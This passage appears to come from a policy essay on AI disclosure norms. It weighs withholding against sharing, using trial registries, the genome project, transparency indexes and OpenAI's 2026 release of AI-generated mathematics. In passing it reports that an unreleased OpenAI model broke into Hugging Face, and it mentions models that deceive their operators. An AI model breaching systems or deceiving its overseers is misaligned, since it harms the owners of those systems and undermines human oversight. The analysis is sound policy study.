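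In biology, a defence can take years to reach everyone. The COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop, which was unusually fast, and factories then had to make billions of doses. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make it, one would probably release it eventually, perhaps by accident. The 1977–78 influenza epidemic probably began with a virus from a research laboratory, according to genetic evidence that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

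Two facts weaken this contrast. First, making a pathogen takes laboratory skill that people can't get from a paper, though Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that synthetic biology explicitly aims to reduce the need for that skill. Second, some biological information mainly helps defenders. Vaccine makers began designing vaccines within days of Chinese scientists publishing the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. A single disclosure rule for all of biology would therefore be too crude.

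Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. Many misuses of AI, however, cannot be fixed with anything like a software patch. If a new method makes it easy to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, defenders must change the habits of millions of people.

### Leaks, rediscovery and internal use

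Withholding prevents harm only while it keeps dangerous work from people who would misuse it, and this may not be long. People probably learn that something is possible much sooner than they learn how to do it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, though he couldn't infer from their silence how to build one. Similarly, rumours of someone else's breakthrough were enough for OpenAI to start work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

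Rivals also learn or rediscover the methods, and the four-month gap between the best closed and downloadable models suggests that secrecy often delays them by months rather than years. A few months can be enough to patch the most important software, if the developer tells its maintainers, but not to protect the world against a new pathogen. Secrecy therefore has to last longest in biology, where a leak would be most serious. That makes it more important to guard such work well and to use the time to build defences.

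Secrecy also doesn't reduce the danger a model poses inside the company. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger comes from developing a technology, so withholding a finished model prevents none of the harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a model becomes dangerous only when it is deployed, which the Hugging Face breach contradicts. A developer that withholds a model also loses outside experts who might have spotted a problem, and Bostrom valued their scrutiny as a correction for developers' optimism.

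The size of h varies more within each kind of withheld work than between them:

| Withheld work | Harm h is likely to be small | Harm h is likely to be large |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Safety techniques; training methods that rivals already know or will soon find | Training methods that would bring many more developers to the frontier or remove a careful leader's chance to slow down |
| Models | Models no stronger than those anyone can download; access through the developer's servers with working safeguards | Downloadable weights of a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, since nobody can recall them |
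| Test findings | Lists of the tests a company has run; faults it has already fixed; evidence of caution that rivals can check | Instructions for repeating a dangerous result; proof of a breakthrough when rivals are close and a small lead could decide the race |
| Discoveries | Most mathematical proofs; software flaws after users have installed the patch | Unpatched flaws in widely used software; designs for pathogens that have no available defence |

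## Disclosure norms among researchers and companies

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation that people in a field will make a certain kind of work available. Much withheld work would do little harm if others had it, and stays private because its owner would lose by sharing it. A norm can get owners to release such work without a law, but only if they face consequences for breaking it.

### When a selfish developer would share

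In the earlier example, a developer lost $60 million by publishing a training method, so it kept the method secret. It might decide otherwise if it belonged to a group of developers that regularly shared their methods and cut off any member that held one back. Call the one-time gain from withholding g, and the value of the others' work v per period. The discount factor, δ, is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth today. A developer that withholds gains g now and loses v in every later period, a loss worth δv/(1 − δ) today. Sharing pays when this loss is at least as large as g, which rearranges to:

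δ ≥ g/(g + v)

With g = 60 and v = 10, the discount factor must be at least 60/70, or about 0.86. If a period is a year, a developer could discount the future by almost 17% a year and still share. But the discount factor must also account for the chance that the group breaks up. A company that discounts money at 10% a year would need to be about 94% sure each year that the others will still be sharing the following year.

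The condition assumes that the others notice withholding. If they catch it only a quarter of the time, the expected punishment falls to a quarter and the threshold rises to 60/62.5, or 0.96. If they never catch it, no amount of patience is enough to sustain disclosure. Withholding a training method comes close to this case, because a rival looking at a strong new model can't easily tell whether it came from a better method or more chips.

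The arrangement also fails when a lead compounds. Suppose the withheld method helps a company build a better research model, and so gains it 60 in the first year and at least 10 in every later year. The later gains fully offset what it loses by being cut off, and a patient company has more reason to withhold than an impatient one. Pulling ahead also lowers v, because the leader has less to learn from the others.

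A company that breaks a disclosure norm is hard to punish because it can still read everyone else's published papers. The others can cut it off only by sharing their research within a closed group or by giving up publication, which would punish universities too. AI companies' retreat from publishing looks a little like such a punishment, though each company had its own reasons to stop.

### Daily release of the human genome

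In February 1996, the leaders of the laboratories sequencing the human genome met in Bermuda and agreed to put any assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters online, preferably within 24 hours. This schedule, part of what became known as the Bermuda Principles, left laboratories no time to write a paper or look for genes worth patenting before they released the data.

The conditions for sharing were unusually good. No laboratory could finish the genome alone, so each needed the others' data, and a single raw stretch was worth little by itself. Anyone could check the public database to see whether a laboratory had uploaded its share. The main funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, backed the sharing rule, and a laboratory that broke it risked losing its next grant.

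Celera, the private company whose restricted gene data slowed later research, used the public project's data in its own draft of the genome. The public project's funders could discipline the laboratories they paid, but Celera did not need their money, so they had no way to make it share its own data in return.

### Clinical trials before and after legal force

Medical journals once got private companies to follow a disclosure norm. American law already required sponsors to register certain trials in a public database, but between May and July 2004 the drug industry registered only 66% of the trials it was required to, compared with 95% for the NIH, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. That year, a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would not consider a trial starting after 1 July 2005 unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling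 patients. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. Submissions of cancer trials to the database rose about tenfold between April and September that year.

Compliance was uneven, even though registration is cheap and drug companies want papers in good journals because doctors read them. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten top journals were unregistered, so some editors were either not checking or not applying the rule. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations on one national registry in Japan peaked at the September deadline and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Part of that fall was the end of a backlog.

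Publishing a trial's results is harder for a company than registering the trial, because the results may be bad. A 2007 US law required sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of collecting the main data, but for a decade people disagreed about which trials it covered. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported results. A 2015 study found that 13% had reported on time and 38% had reported at all. In 2017, a new rule settled which trials the law covered and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

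In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the clarified rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% at some point. The improvement over earlier studies was probably smaller than it appears, since those studies included trials that the law didn't cover. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018.

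Regulators rarely punished anyone for failing to report clinical trial results. DeVito and colleagues counted 2,487 trials that breached reporting rules. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. In March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It put the share of trials with no results at 29.6% (FDA, 2026).

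The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers, mostly blame missed deadlines and staff turnover. The 2019 data partly support both explanations. Companies reported on time more often than other sponsors, and the US government, which has no commercial motive to hide results, did so least often, for 31.4% of its trials. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as one would expect if some were suppressing unfavourable results.

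The trials suggest that a duty to disclose AI work would probably achieve little if nobody enforced it. They also suggest that it is worth clearly defining who must report what before debating fines.

### GPT-2 and the first AI publication norms

In 2019, OpenAI tried to start a norm of caution by releasing GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and watching for misuse between releases. It hoped other laboratories would weigh the same risks before publishing.

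Few other groups followed OpenAI in delaying release. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, and in September Salesforce released a slightly larger model. When OpenAI published the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay worked or that it was unnecessary. A norm of delay is more fragile than a norm of sharing, because a single laboratory that releases early can end the delay for all of them, whereas if half of all laboratories share their work, everyone still gets half the benefit.

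In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies in 2016, advised researchers to describe the possible harms of their work in their papers, and advised conferences to consider those harms in review. Conferences could enforce this on people who submitted papers, but not on companies that stopped submitting them.

Partnership on AI now tracks what companies make public about the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 documents. The leading organisations had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and breaches of their policies, while the others had made limited progress. The public knows more than before about how people use AI, but still does not know how common serious incidents are.

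### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The broadest measure of voluntary disclosure in AI is an annual score out of 100. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 34 items about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The research team compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with an AI agent helping to search.

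The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

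Companies' behaviour has changed less since 2024 than the fall in scores suggests. The team rewrote the items for 2025 and made several stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Much of the earlier rise also came from a change in method, because in 2024 companies could disclose new information in the reports they submitted.

The drop in participation is better evidence that the norm has weakened. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

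Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain nothing from a high one. If that is right, an index can raise the lowest scores but will do little to make the leading companies more open. Google and OpenAI got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size.

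A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a company's disclosures benefit others much. The index gives as much credit for disclosing carbon emissions as for disclosing risk tests, and it scores each company's flagship model, so a company could score well while keeping a stronger model internal.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have made the most organised recent attempt to set a norm for AI companies. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, after a workshop of about 60 people in the Netherlands and eight months of drafting. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported more than 130 signatories at publication, and the number soon passed 2,600.

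Under one proposal, collaborations between mathematicians and companies would meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of each other. They would disclose the tools and computing power behind a result, credit the earlier work it draws on, take responsibility for its correctness and submit it to peer review. They could publish a press release or blog post alongside a paper, but not in place of one. Companies would also let employees and contributors speak openly about corporate policies.

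One complaint behind the declaration was the delay between announcing a result and publishing the methods. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but a journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Yet the declaration sets no deadline for publishing a result and does not call on companies to release the models that produced it. A company could comply fully and still withhold a proof for years, provided it made no announcement.

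Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have recognised standing in universities and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their field. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that by September, 25 Fields Medal winners were protesting about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics.

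### Who can punish an AI company?

Security researchers can give a software maker a deadline to fix a flaw and publish the flaw when the deadline passes. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable way to pressure it into disclosing unpublished work. Journals and conferences have little leverage because the company can announce results on its own website, and grant funders have little because frontier developers don't depend on research grants.

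Recruits could refuse to join AI companies. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, has urged mathematicians not to work for them and to turn down their gifts and partnerships, according to *News, rumors, gossip*. But refusing hurts the recruit more than the company, because university jobs are insecure and the company can hire someone else. A boycott would have more effect among the few people who know how to train frontier models, though most of them already work for these companies.

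Customers have more bargaining power. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing information about data, computing and other inputs. A bank has good reason to ask a supplier where its training data came from, but much less reason to ask for a method that would help the supplier's rivals. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are also not frontier developers, and they may simply be using openness to stand out.

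AI companies want the credibility that expert reviewers can give their results. OpenAI consulted outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, about its disproof of a longstanding conjecture. Such experts could refuse to comment unless the company also published how much computing power it used and which attempts failed. Companies are coming to rely less on experts to confirm that a proof is correct, because they can write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check it. But a check in Lean doesn't show whether the result matters. Litt told Gizmodo that the results AI start-ups rush out are mostly correct and "also not very interesting".

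Professional bodies can also encourage disclosure through what they choose to recognize. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, pays only after a solution has been published in a suitable outlet and two years have passed. A frontier developer doesn't need the money but might want the recognition. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thinks his colleagues "have more influence than they think" (quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, 2026). They would have to use that influence together, because a company turned away by one expert can ask another.

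Weak pressure can still be enough when companies lose little by sharing. If withholding a proof or a list of completed safety tests gains a company 2 instead of 60, and v is still 10, the discount factor needs to be only about 0.17, or 0.44 if outsiders notice just a quarter of the breaches. A missing list of tests is also easy to spot once other companies publish theirs. Companies lose more by sharing training methods, which are also easy to hide, so a norm that no funder or regulator backs probably won't get companies to disclose them.

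## An independent advisory body and the release of AI-generated mathematics

In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a large number of mathematical results that it had not published, nine mathematicians took on the job of getting the company to disclose them. Proofs should be the easiest thing for outside experts without legal powers to get an AI company to disclose, because the company loses little by publishing them and wants the credit.

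### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI had published mathematics from unreleased models before. In May it shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. By then, according to the company, other researchers had built on the May result.

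On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company had taken up after hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a protest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text and the signatories. The medallists wrote that famous problems are useful because solving one has usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then explain, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. A company that treats the problem as a test of its model can get the answer without developing new ideas or making them understandable to others. The medallists also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to the earlier work behind them.

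Terence Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before, but Howlett reports that Tao now saw companies racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society". Within two weeks, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration.

The medallists objected to haste more than to secrecy, and a company can answer a complaint about haste by withholding its results for longer. On 21 September OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but gave no details. For the next 15 days, mathematicians working on an open problem could not know whether OpenAI already had a proof. Some may have kept working on a problem the model had solved, or dropped one it hadn't. This is the clearest harm from withholding in the episode, and OpenAI could have avoided much of it by naming the problems.

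### Nine unpaid advisers

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, went public on the same day. OpenAI had approached some of the group's members about setting up an external advisory board. Those members agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead, and invited the others to join. The nine members include Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard and the physicist Edward Witten. They take no payment. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and helps it with computing, legal advice and communications.

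The group has only an advisory role. It publishes its recommendations and offers them to any AI company whose models are likely to have a large effect on mathematics. Members respect the confidentiality of what companies tell them. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members had signed nothing else that restricts what they say in public or whose advice they seek.

The group's main advantage over a company's own board is that it publishes its advice, so anyone can compare its recommendations with what OpenAI did next. Its weakness is that it sees only what a company chooses to show it. If OpenAI had kept its results secret, the group would have had nothing to advise on, whereas a body with legal powers could at least have demanded access.

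Martin Hairer was the only member who had also signed the medallists' declaration, and he expected criticism. He conceded that nine people could not represent all mathematicians, that companies could ignore the group, and that they would try to use whatever it said for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies release results if they refused to explain how to do it better. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. The declaration called on the companies to address these problems urgently, so he felt it would be hypocritical to refuse the first chance to talk to one.

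Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that OpenAI could easily have hired academic mathematicians if it had the slightest interest in meeting academic standards. Employees would have known those standards as well as the independent group did, but hiring them could not have replaced the group, because they would have been less free to say publicly that OpenAI had fallen short.

### The recommendations of 29 September

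The group asked mathematicians through a form on its website how OpenAI should release its results, and received more than 600 replies in about a week. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a "clear plurality" supported the recommendations, though a plurality may be less than half. People with strong views were more likely to fill in the form. The replies were useful for finding objections and ideas, but they are weak evidence of what mathematicians as a whole wanted.

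The group opened the document by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. It said it did not endorse the practice and had written the rest of its advice only because companies were already doing it.

If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wanted it released in the usual way, through a preprint, submission to a journal, and talks to colleagues. Most of the group's advice concerns papers that nobody yet understands. It said a company should first use its models to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its own model found the ideas independently. The company should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a readable introduction and precise statements. The group accepted that models might do this imperfectly, but thought companies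 should still try.

The company should then put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, where each has a permanent identifier and readers can see every revision. For every result, it should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. It should also state how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. Without the number of failures, outsiders can't tell a model that solves most of the problems it attempts from one that solves a few out of thousands.

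The group wanted companies to check proofs in Lean as far as possible. It also wanted results "as soon as possible", whereas the Leiden Declaration sets no deadline. If formalizing a proof (writing it out in Lean) would cause an unacceptable delay, the group said the company should publish the paper anyway and state clearly how much of it a computer has checked.

Finally, companies should pay for the work of understanding what their models produce. Existing non-profit institutions would decide where the money goes, so that neither the companies nor the group could steer the research. This is the closest the recommendations come to charging a company for an externality, since a company that publishes a proof nobody understands gets the credit at once and leaves other people to explain it.

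### What OpenAI released on 6 October

A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports, citing the manuscripts' repository, that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. One problem can have several manuscripts. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 manuscripts on 40 problems in theoretical computer science.

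*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release in its first four days. By OpenAI's count, the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. Counting every result, including partial ones, raises the rate to about 9%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, though the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

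The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive way of running a model for the public. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. At that price, attempts on all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Explaining the results could take far longer than producing them. If a specialist needed a month for each of the 372 problems, the whole set would take one person 31 years.

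Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the problems, or about 156. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of the Lean proofs and rerunning the checks without understanding any of the mathematics. OpenAI warned that some of the other results might have errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. These are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but an error in one can affect others that depend on it. For example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a computer could always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from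 the release.

The most celebrated paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros lie on one line in the middle of a strip. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing slice at each edge of the strip. The new paper rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

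Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. They did so less than two weeks after publication, and at least one follow-up paper had already appeared. This is good evidence that disclosure can produce spillovers quickly when specialists care about the result. But this case is more favourable than most, because a person had edited the paper to make it readable, and few of the other 371 problems could attract so many experts.

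OpenAI credited the group's advice in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It followed some recommendations much more closely than others:

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it was important to continue |
| Release results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, kept old versions public, and said it was exploring alternatives |
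| Give prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Gave both for ten results |
| Give the time and computing cost of every result | Gave an average |
| Check proofs in Lean as far as possible | Supplied complete proofs for 42% of problems and promised more |
| Say how many problems the model failed to solve | Gave the approximate number it had attempted |
| Pay for human understanding through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

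OpenAI kept the model private but said it was working to release it responsibly. According to Constantin, the group called publishing the papers a beginning and warned of a "two-tier system" in which companies with private models leave other mathematicians behind.

### Should the company have done the work at all?

The Association for Human Mathematics, another new body, opposed the release in a statement on 7 October. Mathematicians had launched the association in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement. AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central demand while using its name for legitimacy. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power", denied that the release advanced mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

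The accusation about the group's demand is accurate. OpenAI consulted the group and cited its advice, then rejected its first request. Hairer had predicted something like this. But the public could see the contradiction only because the group publishes its recommendations, which let critics check OpenAI's account of itself.

The statement's claim that the release did not advance mathematics is harder to accept. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) noted that people had widely mocked one of its lines, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". He asked readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian who sent him pages of strange new formulas. Aaronson expected mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 sets of papers to do many new things with them. He wanted his colleagues to press AI companies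 to behave better, including over the pace of AI development, but he objected to treating new knowledge as worthless because of where it came from.

The association has a stronger argument about who is harmed. A graduate student who has spent three years on a problem can lose the main result of a thesis overnight. Publishing the proof promptly saves the student from wasting a fourth year, but only stopping the testing, the association's first request, would have prevented the loss.

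OpenAI replied that it must keep testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for scientists. It had also announced free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. That narrows the gap between the company and the universities but does not close it, because the offer did not include the internal model.

If OpenAI had obeyed the first request, no one could have used the model on these problems until its release. Mathematicians would then have had a fairer chance at the credit, but everyone would have got the results later. Under the disclosure test, that delay seems unjustified unless it prevents very large harm to careers and training. The harm might be large, because the field depends on students learning to do research by solving problems. A narrower rule, such as having companies avoid problems that students have registered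 as thesis topics, could protect more students while delaying fewer results, although a public register would also show rivals where to look.

### What the Harvard summit proposed

On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt to AI. Their conclusions, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), are closer to the advisory group's position than to the association's. The participants wanted lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians, and did not call for a boycott.

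Departments have hired and promoted people mainly for proving theorems first. Under the summit's most useful proposals, they would also give serious credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, and for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with what an AI has done. A student whose problem OpenAI solved would then still get credit for their work. The change would also help find people to explain disclosed proofs, because a young mathematician who spends a year explaining an AI's theorem currently takes a career risk. Universities can make this change without any company's permission, though they will have to agree on how to judge the work.

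The participants also said that authors remain responsible for understanding what they publish, even if it has been checked formally or by an AI. OpenAI's release fell well short of this standard, and most of it probably could not have met it, because so few people could have understood 722 papers in a few weeks.

### A second request, and a proof from Anthropic

At the end of October, the group asked OpenAI to release a further result immediately, according to a Mastodon post of 27 October that quoted the request (theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI had asked particular scientists to lead the work on the result, and had said it was delaying release until the Lean version was complete. The group replied that, by OpenAI's own account, the Lean version was now complete, so there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

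The quoted passage does not name the result, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI gave way, but it does show how a company can use good standards as a reason for delay. The group itself recommended Lean proofs, and choosing respected scientists to explain a result sounds like support for human understanding. But this gives those scientists a head start on everyone else, which conflicts with the group's principle that mathematicians should organise this work themselves.

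In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that it was correct. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a version in ordinary language. He first said that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000.

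The group had offered its advice to every AI company, and had asked for readable write-ups and a summary of how the model reached its result. Alpöge's release met the recommendation on Lean better than most of OpenAI's papers had, but did not follow the one on exposition. A short account of the main ideas would have helped, even if he was right that a 60,000-page paper would help nobody, and the group's request to "do the best they can" covers this situation. Anyone can now rely on the theorem, but mathematicians who want to use its methods elsewhere must first extract them from the code.

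### What the group changed

OpenAI had apparently already decided to release its results when it asked the group how to do so, so the group deserves little credit for the proofs coming out. Waiting for its advice may even have added a week or so to the delay. Any influence it had was on the details that came with the papers: the revision history, the computing figures, the ten summaries and the promise of money. OpenAI might have published some of these anyway. It had given a success rate before, for instance, and AI companies were already using Lean.

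OpenAI followed the recommendations that were easy to adopt and rejected those that would have put it at a disadvantage. Stopping the tests would have meant giving up publicity and a way of measuring its models, and publishing every prompt might have taught rivals how to get more out of theirs. One would expect this outcome when an advisory body can embarrass a company but cannot punish it. Such a body is still worth having, because this one cost almost nothing and left a public standard for judging the next release.

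Some changes would strengthen the design. A company that asks for advice could agree beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. It could also give the group a dated list of the problems its models have solved, which the group would publish if the proofs did not follow within, say, a month. The list would contain some mistakes, as the three withdrawals suggest, but it would spare mathematicians another fortnight of guessing. The group would also need paid staff, funded by someone other than the companies, since nine professors cannot oversee hundreds of papers at once in their spare time.

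### Other sciences

The arrangement should transfer best to theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, where outsiders can study a result on paper and publication is rarely dangerous. About a tenth of the problems in OpenAI's October release already came from theoretical computer science.

An advisory body would work less well in drug discovery or materials science. A computer can check a proof overnight, but an outside adviser can't tell whether a proposed drug works without months of laboratory tests. Publishing a promising molecule too early can also destroy the chance of a patent, so a firm would have good commercial reasons to reject advice that OpenAI could accept with only some extra paperwork. The firm would also be less likely to announce the discovery, and without an announcement the advisers would have nothing to discuss.

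The design is least suitable for work that could help someone do harm. The group asked the whole profession for its views and published its advice, and neither step would be safe if the subject were an unpatched flaw in hospital software or a way to make a virus more infectious. Advisers on such findings would have to work mostly in private, so the public could no longer check whether the company had listened to them.

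## Reporting dangerous capabilities in public or in confidence

A developer with evidence of a dangerous capability wants defenders to learn about it before attackers do. Computer security researchers have faced the same problem for decades, and most handle it through coordinated disclosure.

### Coordinated disclosure, from software flaws to AI

Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells its maker in private. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the details, which gives slow users a reason to install the patch and helps other researchers look for similar mistakes. Many finders also set a deadline for publication, because without one a maker could save money by leaving the flaw alone and hoping nobody else finds it. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

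The process gets harder when dozens of products contain the same faulty code. The finder can then turn to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which tracks down the makers and gets them to agree on a publication date.

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a similar process for AI after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, think tanks and universities. Dual-use capabilities are those that people can use for both harm and defence. Whoever found one, whether the developer, an outside evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator would check and sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the danger, such as the agencies that protect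 power grids, other AI companies, or firms that make DNA to order.

In one of their imagined cases, a company discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the test result, the company tightens its security, and federal agencies work with the company to find and patch flaws across several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar skills and finds few flaws left to exploit.

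A dangerous capability is harder to deal with than a software flaw because no patch can eliminate it. The company can restrict its own model, but another developer will probably build one with the same capability, so defenders have to fix whatever the capability threatens. For some dangers, such as a model that deceives its operators, O'Brien and colleagues found no agency with clear responsibility. Many of their interviewees also thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company unsure what to report may report everything to avoid blame, or very little for fear that the law won't protect it.

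Companies worry that officials will leak their trade secrets. Testers could also face prosecution for what they find, because someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may be breaking the law by receiving them.

The proposed office would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that it would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, which works out to $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That covers sorting the reports but not fixing the problems they describe.

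### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic was in much the same position as the company in that imagined case. It had used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks to search for unknown software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

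Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced the capability and a programme to help defenders use it. The company released the model's benchmark scores and technical details of some flaws that software makers had already patched. It withheld details of the other flaws and let only programme members use the model.

For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, so the hash doesn't help attackers. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had written exactly that text by April.

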